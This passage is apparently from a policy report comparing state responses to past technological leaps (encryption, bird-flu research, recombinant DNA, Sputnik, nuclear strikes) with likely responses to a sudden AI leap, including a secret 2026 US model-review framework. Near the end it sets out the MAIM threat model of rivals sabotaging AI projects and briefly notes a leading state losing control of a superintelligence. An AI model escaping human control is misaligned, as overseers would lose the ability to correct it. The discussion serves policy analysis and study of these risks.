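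In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, so American companies sold weakened versions abroad while foreign companies sold strong ones. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. The government had also begun to lose in court. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that its source code was a form of speech. In January 2000 the Clinton administration allowed companies to export most commercial encryption after a single review.

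The controls did delay strong encryption in ordinary foreign products for most of a decade. A 1992 forecast that the government would keep restricting encryption would have been right for years and then wrong.

The best-known case from biology is research on bird flu, and it involved two governments. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December a US advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The government could only request this. Flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for sixty days, but the pause lasted a year.

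The plan then ran into trouble because vaccine researchers and health officials in many countries had good reasons to see the full papers, and nobody could find a legal way to give the details only to them. Fouchier had also already described the results at a conference in Malta. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending the paper to *Science*, and then granted it. Both papers were out by the end of June.

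### What makes a secret last

Secrecy worked best when the people with the knowledge wanted to keep it secret. The physicists of 1940 were few, they knew each other, and many had fled the government they were hiding their work from. Davida and Bernstein, by contrast, saw their own government as the problem. Secrecy also failed when a large group needed the knowledge, as banks needed encryption and vaccine researchers needed the flu papers.

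The value of secrecy also depends on what a rival needs besides knowledge. Mark and Scher note that the basic science of the atomic bomb was public before the war, but that making a weapon required enormous plants. The need for these plants kept smaller powers from building a bomb even when the physics was well known. Encryption had no similar barrier, since anyone with a computer could write an encryption program.

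The rest depends on how fast others would make the same discovery. Suppose k rival groups are each finding it at a rate of r per year, and n insiders each leak at a rate of l per year. If these events are independent, the chance that the secret survives for t years is

e^(−(kr + nl)t).

With three rivals who would each need two years on average, kr is 1.5. With 200 insiders who each have about a 0.5% chance of leaking in a year, nl is 1. The secret then has a 29% chance of lasting six months. Cutting the insiders to 20 raises this to 45%. Even with no leaks it would be only 47%, because security clearances and locked rooms don't stop rivals from working on the same problem. The rates are also not really independent, since a rival who learns that a discovery exists will look harder for it, as the Soviet Union did after Flyorov's letter.

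Some of these conditions favor secrecy in AI and others work against it. Frontier developers already hide their methods from competitors, so a government that asks for secrecy is asking them to do more of the same. A rival also needs a great many chips, which Mark and Scher compare to fissile material. But the leading companies often make similar advances within months of each other, and their customers want the results.

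### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher examine a law, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, that would let government agencies classify AI research, including private research. They think it would immediately face First Amendment problems. American courts presume that a rule forbidding publication in advance, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. To defend it, the government would have to show that publication threatened "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. Officials would therefore have to persuade a judge that a particular paper about training methods was that dangerous, probably while experts disagreed.

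A nuclear case shows that a court might block publication and the information might still get out. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had relied largely on public sources. That September a newspaper printed a letter from someone else with similar information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on whether the government can constitutionally treat information as "born secret" when private people produce it.

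Mark and Scher think courts would probably extend this protection to the algorithms used to train a model, since engineers write, read and discuss them, but probably not to the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because people don't use these to communicate. A government could then restrict a finished model more easily than the idea behind it. But if the leap is mainly an idea, officials would most want to hide that idea. Mark and Scher also think that restricting either one would need a new act of Congress.

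Prosecuting a leak can mean revealing more secrets in open court, so officials often punish leaks quietly inside their agencies. As a result, even the enforcement of secrecy leaves few public traces.

A government can avoid most of these problems by getting people to agree to secrecy. Employees with security clearances promise to submit what they write for review, and in 1980 the Supreme Court upheld such a promise against a former CIA officer who had broken it. An AI company can also agree to hold back a result. Such agreements need no statute and seldom lead to lawsuits, which makes them the most likely form of secrecy after a sudden leap.

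### The unpublished review framework

The US government has already set up such an arrangement, and has kept its terms secret too. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before their release. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Some details came out anyway a few days later, when *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption named in its title.

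On 9 September, 28 organizations, including the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, asked President Trump to publish the framework. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, described them as coming from both left and right. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential. But they argued that the government was getting early access to powerful models, and with it the power to deny them to the public. They also argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own law.

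The non-profit group Protect Democracy had sued a week earlier. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says that the executive branch is choosing, without any legal authority, which companies may release products and which customers may use them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government agreed in September to produce documents but then withheld the important ones.

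The government's refusal letter of 30 October gives some details of the 30 records it withheld in full, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The framework is seven pages long. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, naming the "trusted partners" who may use a model before its release. For the framework's legal basis, the government cited a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld. It said unauthorized disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

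Outsiders therefore can't tell how voluntary the framework is. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's hidden role to "a secret regulatory regime".

### The weaknesses in encryption

In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing research on its models' ability to find weaknesses in cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use.

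The companies handled later findings very differently. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm, withheld their methods and would not give exact dates for the discoveries. They said the public faced no immediate threat.

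The government had been at work for months by then. VandeHei reports that private talks began in the summer, after the companies told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that the mathematics was advancing much faster than expected. The administration asked them to pause. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did, but Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two people who said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stopped. Anthropic had been waiting since October, and Google's research nearly stopped in November. A forecaster relying on public records in mid-November would have found no American reaction.

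The pause is still hard to score. Under the usual definition it counts as inaction, because a request is not a binding measure, even though three of the most advanced developers had stopped an entire line of research. The NSA is considering going further, with security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography, limits on what commercial users can do, and a right to see important findings first. It is unclear whether these would be formal requirements. China has had a rule like the last of these for software flaws since 2021, which requires companies that find a flaw in their products to tell the government within two days.

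The case fits the argument for secrecy well, because the leap consisted of mathematics and the few companies that had it were willing to cooperate. It also shows the limits of secrecy. People can only protect themselves by moving to newer encryption standards, so the NSA had to warn them. On 2 December it called for an immediate acceleration of that move, citing disclosures from AI companies, but the same day it joined other agencies in denying any "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the mixed messages confused even security experts and how the price of bitcoin plunged. Rivals could also infer from the warnings that there was something to find, and the companies' assurance that the newer standards are safe narrowed where to look.

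Two companies had found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others will too. One of the people Geo News cites said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects foreign companies to do the research that Americans may not, and said, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to decide who sees such work. Altman and Soghoian could both be right if secrecy only has to last until the most important systems have changed their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing their encryption in the first half of 2027, and many organizations will take longer.

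## The view that states will do little or act too late

People who expect inaction think most governments will respond to a sudden leap in AI capability with only requests, hearings and reports. They expect binding rules to come too late to change the outcome, if at all. For example, when American officials wanted AI companies to stop looking for weaknesses in encryption, they asked the companies to stop rather than ordering them to.

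### Why governments do little

Legislators can deal with only a few subjects at once. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, looked up the bills that members of the US Congress introduced after several biomedical breakthroughs. One was in vitro fertilization (IVF), which led to its first birth in England in July 1978. Between 1977 and 1982 members introduced 32 bills that mentioned IVF, but 30 of them were really about abortion and when life begins, and neither of the other two passed. Few bills on any subject become law, and Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how to govern AI, count only 27 that did in 2023.

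Most of the people who understand AI well work for the companies that a law would restrict. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025), companies released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford researchers tracked in 2022. About 70% of new AI PhDs now go into industry, up from about 20% two decades ago. Chesterman adds that most states outside the European Union have hesitated to pass AI laws because they fear driving innovation elsewhere. A company that finds a bill too strict and a campaigner who finds it too weak can also both help to defeat it.

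Even a willing and well-informed legislature would struggle to write good rules early. David Collingridge, who studied the social effects of technology, described this problem in 1980, and scholars call it the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, governments could still change its course, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

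Britain's response to the car is a good example of a state acting late. Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905) reports that an official of Britain's motoring clubs named dust as the chief reason people disliked cars. A farsighted government acting on that complaint would have improved road surfaces. In 1930, 7,300 people died on British roads, and Tes' *Wheels of change* describes the Road Traffic Act of that year as the first serious attempt to control the traffic. By then Britain had about a million private cars, whose owners could vote. The Act abolished the 20 mph speed limit, which most drivers ignored, and Parliament did not require new drivers to take a test until the mid-1930s.

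The rules eventually caught up, and annual deaths later fell to about 3,500, with twenty times as many cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds the same pattern in much environmental regulation, where governments act late but still reduce the harm. Late action works best when officials already understand how the damage happens, as they do with a known pollutant. It also requires the damage to be gradual and reversible. The article lists broad, weakly defined technological capabilities, a description that fits AI, among the hardest risks to manage. If the leap took only weeks, governments would have no time to catch up.

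California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill, shows how quickly an early rule can become outdated. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock point out that changing the threshold would have required a new bill.

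### Not noticing, not agreeing and choosing to wait

Officials may miss a leap, disagree about what to do, or decide to wait, and all three look the same from outside. *Inaction and public policy* (McConnell and 't Hart, 2019) distinguishes five types of inaction. Inadvertent inaction comes from blind spots, for instance when each layer of an agency softens bad news before passing it up. Imposed inaction occurs when officials give up because others can block them. Reluctant inaction occurs when they lack the money or a tool that works. Calculated inaction is a decision to wait, and ideological inaction comes from a belief that the state should leave the matter to others.

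The reason for a state's inaction matters to a forecast because a leap in AI capability would affect each type of inaction differently. A striking demonstration can make a government notice what it had missed, as the British calculations helped to do for the atomic bomb after two slow years. It may not end a deadlock between sides that already accept the danger but disagree about the remedy. A government that is waiting on purpose could move quickly, especially if it has decided what it is waiting for. One without staff or legal powers would still be unable to act even after everyone agreed. The reason is often hard to establish, though, since politicians who could not get their way may later claim that they chose to wait.

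Government inaction can even have the effect of a ban. In the late 1970s, US rules required an ethics board to approve any federally funded IVF research. The board lost its funding in a mix-up over which body would take over its work, and nobody revived it. From then until Congress dropped the requirement in 1993, researchers could not get the approval they needed.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 and 1973 American researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. *Trust in Science* describes a letter published in July 1974 in which a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins. The other would have combined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, with DNA that copies itself. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar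 in California, largely behind closed doors (Brandt 2025, *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*). They partly lifted the moratorium and called for safety guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most recombinant DNA research, issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, stresses in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they were not regulations, which have more legal force. A university that broke them risked losing its federal grants, but a company without grants could ignore them.

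Many people therefore expected Congress to pass a law. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that federal legislation would eventually control the research, and Time's *Doomsday* referred to "impending federal legislation" that would cover industry too. A committee of federal agencies had concluded that only a new law could cover every laboratory, and the Carter administration drafted one. Members of Congress introduced 14 bills between mid-1976 and the end of 1978, by Spivak and colleagues' count, but none became law.

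One reason is that the danger began to look smaller. Experts on infection thought the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, but the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines had not consulted enough of them. In June 1977, 137 participants at a scientific conference signed a letter to Congress against Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. By 1978 researchers had used the technique to make human insulin.

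Congress was also divided over local rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, and several other towns had passed their own ordinances. The House bill would have let federal standards override them, but Kennedy wanted to let towns set stricter rules. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that a House committee chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new version of the bill. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982) notes that most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. At the end of 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, instead told agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate private research under their existing powers.

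Congress failed to legislate because its members disagreed until most of them lost interest, not because they had weighed the evidence and chosen to wait. The failure looks wise today because no epidemic followed, but Congress would have been no better prepared if the early fears had proved correct.

Other countries did write binding rules. From 1978 Britain required laboratories to report genetic engineering work in advance, under an existing workplace safety law. West Germany relied on guidelines until 1989, when a court stopped the chemical company Hoechst from running an insulin plant because no law authorized genetic engineering in factories. Parliament passed one the next year.

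### Cloning after Dolly

On 23 February 1997 newspapers reported that scientists in Scotland had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Nine days later President Clinton banned federal funding for the cloning of human beings and asked private laboratories to hold off. The ban changed little because, since early 1996, a clause that Congress had attached to a spending law had barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, including cloned ones.

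Congress failed to ban human cloning even though hardly any of its members wanted to allow it. By the end of 1998 members had introduced seven bills to ban it, and all of them failed. Members disagreed about embryos that scientists would clone for research and never implant. Opponents of embryo research wanted to ban those too, while supporters of medical research would accept only a ban on cloned babies. The House voted for the wider ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never passed either version. As many as 17 U.S. states enacted their own bans, according to Spivak and colleagues.

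Britain, by contrast, acted quickly on the same question. In November 2001 a court ruled that the country's embryo law did not cover cloned embryos. Nineteen days later Parliament made it a crime to implant one in a woman. The government had a large majority, and its bill dealt only with cloned babies. Part of the case for expecting inaction therefore depends on the American system, in which a minority can stop a bill that nearly everyone partly supports. That part applies less well to parliamentary states and hardly at all to China.

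### The internet and social media

The US government's light rules for the early internet were a deliberate choice. In February 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The next year the Clinton administration announced that private companies should lead online commerce and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. American internet companies grew quickly under these rules, although cheap capital and a large home market helped too.

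China did the opposite in the same month and ordered all international internet traffic to pass through state-run gateways. It later blocked Facebook and Twitter. So a state can control a technology early, despite Collingridge's dilemma, if it is willing to impose broad restrictions before it knows what the harms will be.

Most democracies started out closer to the American approach. The EU, for example, gave websites a similar but narrower protection in 2000. Their laws diverged from American law once the harms of social media became clearer. In 2017, about eleven years after Facebook had opened to the general public, Germany required large platforms to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. The EU and Britain passed broader laws in 2022 and 2023, and in December 2025 Australia began to bar children under 16 from the main platforms.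 The US Congress still has no comparable law. Section 230 has critics in both parties, but they disagree about whether platforms should remove more content or less.

These laws had real effects even though they came late. But the platforms of 2017 were still recognizably the ones people had been complaining about for years. After a fast leap in AI, a law that took eleven years might regulate systems nobody used any more.

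### The argument for waiting

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin that governments are right to hold back. Ball thinks superintelligence will probably arrive within 20 years and takes the risk of AI-assisted bioweapons seriously, but warns that "regulation invites path dependency" because early rules are hard to undo and shape whatever comes next. A government might focus on AI escaping human control when the real danger was a company with too much power, and its rules might then crush the open-source models that could have limited that power. Ball also thinks officials need more certainty than private people do, because they impose their guesses on everyone.

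Adam Thierer is a longtime critic of technology regulation. Winter and Bullock describe his position as "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and help industry set voluntary standards. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018), Thierer attributes the pacing problem, the tendency of law to fall behind technology, partly to governments becoming more dysfunctional and less able to adapt. This dysfunction and inflexibility help explain why governments act late, and are also a reason to doubt that they would do better by acting early.

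Neither argument is a prediction that governments will wait. Ball expects the opposite in many fields, because he thinks therapists, screenwriters and teachers' unions will use regulation to protect their jobs from AI. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, partly because a new generation of "reasoning" models had impressed him. He makes exceptions for measures that would help in almost any future, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections.

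Winter and Bullock base a programme on those exceptions. They accept that governments predict technology badly, citing among other examples a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. But hiring experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that starts when the danger is obvious will finish too late. They recommend that governments avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to write good ones later. The government would collect reports from developers, test their models and keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies. It could also pass rules that take effect only if a stated trigger occurs. They estimate that one reporting rule, which the government later dropped, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

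This answers Ball's objection fairly well, since a testing agency commits a government to much less than a licensing law does. It is less convincing as a prediction, because building capacity also takes money and attention before voters see a problem, and governments lack both. Winter and Bullock themselves report that Britain gives its AI testing institute roughly ten times as much money as the United States gives its own, and that Congress has not seriously considered passing bills for a federal testing system.

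### Whether anyone can act in time

A simple calculation shows why the speed of a leap matters so much. Suppose that Congress has an even chance of passing a law on some new AI danger within four years, and that the chance is the same in every month. The probability of a law within t years is then

1 − 2^(−t/4).

The probability of a law in time is about 41% if the danger takes three years to develop and about 8% if it takes six months. An existing presidential power with an even chance of being used within one month would have a 98% chance of being used within six. These figures assume that the chance of action stays constant from month to month, which is unrealistic because a disaster can raise it suddenly. Without a disaster, though, a government facing a fast leap would mostly have to rely on the powers it already had.

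The cases above only partly support this view. Clinton's funding ban took nine days and needed no new law. The NIH also used existing powers, but its guidelines came almost two years after Berg's letter. In the meantime, the public relied on the scientists' own restraint.

Congress can also act faster than its reputation suggests. In April 2015 Chinese researchers reported that they had edited the genes of human embryos. Eight months later President Obama signed a spending law with a rider that stopped the FDA from considering any treatment that would edit a future child's genes in this way. Congress has to pass spending laws, so a rider can succeed where a separate bill would fail. In 2024 Congress took 50 days to pass a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, although President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing it.

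Existing powers also have to reach the right people. The NIH had influence over biologists because it paid for most of their work. AI companies are mostly privately funded, so a funding ban like Clinton's would hardly affect them, and a president would need something like the export order of June 2026, which came within days of a model's release. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their programme because they fear governments would abuse them, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Their plan would therefore give officials better information after a sudden leap, but not much more power to act on it.

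### How to score inaction

The share of past cases that count as inaction depends heavily on the definition. Among four American cases (recombinant DNA, IVF, cloning and the editing of human embryos), three count if inaction means that Congress passed no new law aimed at the technology within five years. None count if it means that no binding federal measure applied, not even conditions on grants.

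The absence of a special law is also weak evidence that a technology is unregulated. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points out that AI mostly changes activities that existing legal systems already cover. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans must still obey lending law.

McConnell and 't Hart count something as inaction only if officials could plausibly have done something else. A forecaster can apply this by listing the plausible measures before the leap. For example, they might forecast that no federal measure will legally require a US developer to delay, limit or change how it trains, releases or sells the system in the 180 days after it announces a leap. Any binding order or licence condition would prove this wrong, even if critics thought it weak or the government soon lifted it, as it did with the June 2026 order.

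Whether a measure will come too late is a separate forecast and needs its own deadline, such as the day a second company releases an equally capable model. Without a deadline, a supporter of this view could call any measure late as soon as something went wrong.

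## The view that rival states will race, sabotage or bargain

When an American company makes a sudden leap, the US government can regulate the company, pressure it or buy it. Other governments mostly can't, because the developer is outside their jurisdiction. They can set conditions for selling the system in their own markets, as the EU does, but the developer and its government still have the capability. Their remaining options are to copy the work, build their own version, buy access, attack the project or negotiate limits on it. People who hold this view think a state's choice depends mostly on what it believes its rivals are doing.

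### What four governments did about fission

The discovery of fission allows an unusually good comparison between states, because physicists in several countries read the same papers in early 1939. The governments of the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all funded some research, but then made very different decisions.

Britain was the first to pursue an atomic bomb in earnest. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium-235 than people had assumed, and they feared that German scientists had worked out the same thing. The government set up the MAUD Committee within weeks. Winston Churchill approved a bomb project at the end of August 1941, about six weeks before Roosevelt agreed to find out what one would cost. That October Roosevelt proposed a joint effort, but the British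 thought they were ahead and responded coolly. By the summer of 1942 their own advisers had concluded that Britain could not build the plants during the war. The Americans needed them less by then, and British scientists joined the American project in 1943 largely on American terms. Congress ended Britain's access three years later.

Germany had a head start, since its army took control of uranium research in September 1939. In the winter of 1941–42, with the invasion of the Soviet Union going badly, the army asked whether the research could produce a weapon in time to affect the war. It decided that this was unlikely and handed most of the work to a civilian research council. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later wrote that physicists told him to expect nothing for three or four years, so he abandoned the bomb project in 1942. Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues went on working on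 a reactor with a small budget. Historians still argue whether Heisenberg misunderstood the physics of a bomb or didn't push for one.

Japan's army began funding the physicist Yoshio Nishina in Tokyo in 1941. The navy formed its own committee of physicists, which concluded in March 1943 that an atomic bomb was possible but that not even the United States could build one during the war. The navy then gave priority to radar. An American air raid destroyed Nishina's main apparatus in April 1945.

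The Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a uranium commission in July 1940, but the German invasion interrupted the research a year later. Spies in London began sending the British findings to Moscow in the autumn of 1941. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942 and kept it small for three years, although his spies reported on the American project in growing detail. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, he created a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the police and the labour camps as head of the NKVD, the interior ministry. The committee had priority for labour and materials, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. Stalin began this crash programme only after a public demonstration of the bomb, despite having received secret reports for years. Peace had also freed the people and factories that the programme needed,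 so Hiroshima does not explain the whole change.

Knowing the physics therefore did little to help a government decide what to do. The American and British governments pursued the atomic bomb because they feared, wrongly, that Germany would build one first. The German and Japanese experts assumed that a bomb too hard for them to build was also too hard for their enemies. A rival government could make the same mistake about a leap inside an American AI company, especially if its own researchers had recently tried the same method and failed.

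### Sputnik

The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957. It launched a second a month later, with a dog on board. The rocket for America's first attempt exploded on the launch pad on 6 December, in front of television cameras, and the country did not get a satellite into orbit until 31 January 1958.

The US government then created two agencies and a large education programme within eight months:

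| Date in 1958 | Measure | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | The Pentagon sets up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | About $520 million to start |
| 29 July | President Eisenhower signs the law creating the space agency NASA, which opens on 1 October | About $330 million in its first budget year; the agency it replaced had about $100 million |
| 2 September | Eisenhower signs the National Defense Education Act, which pays for student loans and for teaching in science, mathematics and languages | Roughly $1 billion over four years |

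Historians give Sputnik only part of the credit. The United States had announced its own satellite programme in July 1955 and was already giving top priority to long-range missiles. Robert Divine's *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993) describes President Eisenhower as seeing little military danger in the satellite and trying for months to calm the public and hold down spending. Wayne Urban's *More Than Science and Sputnik* (2010) traces the education act to officials and members of Congress who had wanted federal aid to education for years. This fits Kingdon's account of shocks, in which the proposal exists before the event that gets it passed.

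The biggest increase in space spending came later, after a second humiliation. NASA's budget was still below $1 billion in 1961, when the Soviet Union sent the first person into space and an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed. President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a Moon landing that May, and the budget reached almost $6 billion in 1966. A forecaster who uses Sputnik as a guide should expect new agencies and more money for existing plans within a year, but should expect a crash programme to take longer.

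### AlphaGo and China's plan

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that began in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China, and the authorities stopped Chinese media from showing the match live. Two months later China's State Council published a national AI plan. It called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth one trillion yuan, or about $150 billion.

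AlphaGo probably made AI a higher priority for China's leadership and sped up plans that already existed. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called it China's "Sputnik moment" in *AI Superpowers* (2018), and two professors who had advised the Chinese government made the same comparison to the *New York Times* in 2017. But senior engineers had been lobbying for a national programme before the first match, and Chinese ministries published a three-year AI plan in May 2016, only two months after it. The Obama administration's AI reports of October 2016 also gave Chinese officials a reason to respond.

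OpenAI's language model GPT-3 impressed many researchers in 2020, but it did not lead to a national plan in China comparable to the one that followed AlphaGo. A base rate calculated only from Sputnik and AlphaGo would omit such cases and make a state response look almost certain.

### How often states attack a rival's programme

Attacks on nuclear programmes provide the best available record of states trying to stop a rival's leap in capability by force. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Approving a strike and then cancelling it would count as serious consideration.

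Sixteen attacks took place between 1942 and 2007, most of them in wars that had started for other reasons. For example, British commandos, saboteurs and Allied bombers repeatedly attacked a Norwegian plant that supplied German researchers with heavy water. A bombing raid in November 1943 set production back by only a few months.

*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts just two peacetime strikes, Israel's raids on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The total depends on the definition of peacetime. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* also describes American missile strikes on an Iraqi enrichment plant in January 1993 and American and British bombing in December 1998. Both came years after the Gulf War ended, and counting them as peacetime attacks would raise the total to four.

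By common counts, around thirty states have at least explored building nuclear weapons. Israel's two raids hit the programmes of two of them, a base rate of about 7%. Counting wartime attacks adds Germany and Iran and raises the rate to 13%. Fuhrmann names six more states whose programmes others seriously considered attacking before they had the bomb: China, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa. Kennedy's officials discussed using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against China's programme, and Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan that India called off at the last minute. Adding these six brings the total to ten of about thirty, or a third. States have considered attacks much more often than they have carried them out, so a leaked plan is much weaker evidence of a coming attack than it may seem.

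A history of violent conflict between the two states was one of the strongest predictors of whether one attacked the other or seriously considered it. States were also more likely to target highly authoritarian governments and governments whose foreign policy interests differed from their own. Another team reran the analysis with the original data and code and reproduced Fuhrmann and Kreps's published figure for violent conflict. This confirms the arithmetic, but predictions based on so few attacks could still be wrong. Fear of retaliation or condemnation had no clear effect in the statistics, although it mattered in some individual decisions. President George W. Bush, for example, refused Israel's request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback".

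In January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps used these findings to argue that an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied, because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States and had spread its facilities over many sites. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian facilities in June 2025, as the BESA Center's *Israel’s Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025) recounts. The forecast was right for thirteen years, but its main premise was out of date by 2025 because Israel and Iran had fired on each other's territory twice in 2024. A forecaster who kept checking the predictors would have raised the estimate before the attack.

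The record is a much weaker guide to whether China would attack American AI projects. Every strike on a country without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, and the United States is a democracy with thousands of warheads. The only attack in Fuhrmann's survey on a nuclear-armed state's nuclear plant came during a war in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed. China fits the profile of a target better, since it is authoritarian and fought the United States in Korea, but Washington held back from striking it in the early 1960s, before it had a bomb.

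These counts also leave out covert sabotage. Around 2009 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges. It is not counted because no bombs were dropped. Such sabotage is probably a more relevant precedent for AI than bombing.

### Would rivals sabotage a bid for superintelligence?

In one scenario in *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a US government takeover of AI could lead other governments to start their own programmes for fear of being left behind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would go further and disable any project that seemed about to give one state dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after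 the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a superintelligence built by the leading state would threaten its rivals either way, because that state could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. A rival would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. It could then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres or power stations. On this view, an American "Manhattan Project" for AI would be self-defeating, because China would notice the enormous site and not wait for the project to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage already exists and could persuade both sides not to try to build a superintelligence.

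Political scientists call the underlying difficulty the commitment problem. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, takes the idea from a 1995 paper by James Fearon and thinks it creates a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Suppose two states are competing over something worth 100. The weaker one expects a war today to win it 50 on average, with losses of 20, so fighting is worth 30 to it. The leader could offer it 40 to stay at peace, and both would be better off. But if the leader will have superintelligence next year, it will no longer need to hand over the 40, and the weaker state knows this. Unless something can hold the leader to its promise, the weaker state does better by fighting now.

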